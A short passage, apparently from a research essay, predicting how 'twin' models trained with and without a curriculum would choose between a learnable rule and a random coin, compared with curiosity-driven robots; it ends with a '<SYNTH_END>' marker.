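An outside selector never rewards a model for choosing a problem, so the simplest prediction is that the first two twins will choose alike. If the curriculum twin instead chose the coin as readily as the learnable rule, its training would have left it with a preference for uncertain outcomes. A twin's choices would resemble those of the curious robots only if they shifted toward the learnable rule and the shift disappeared once the twin had mastered the rule.
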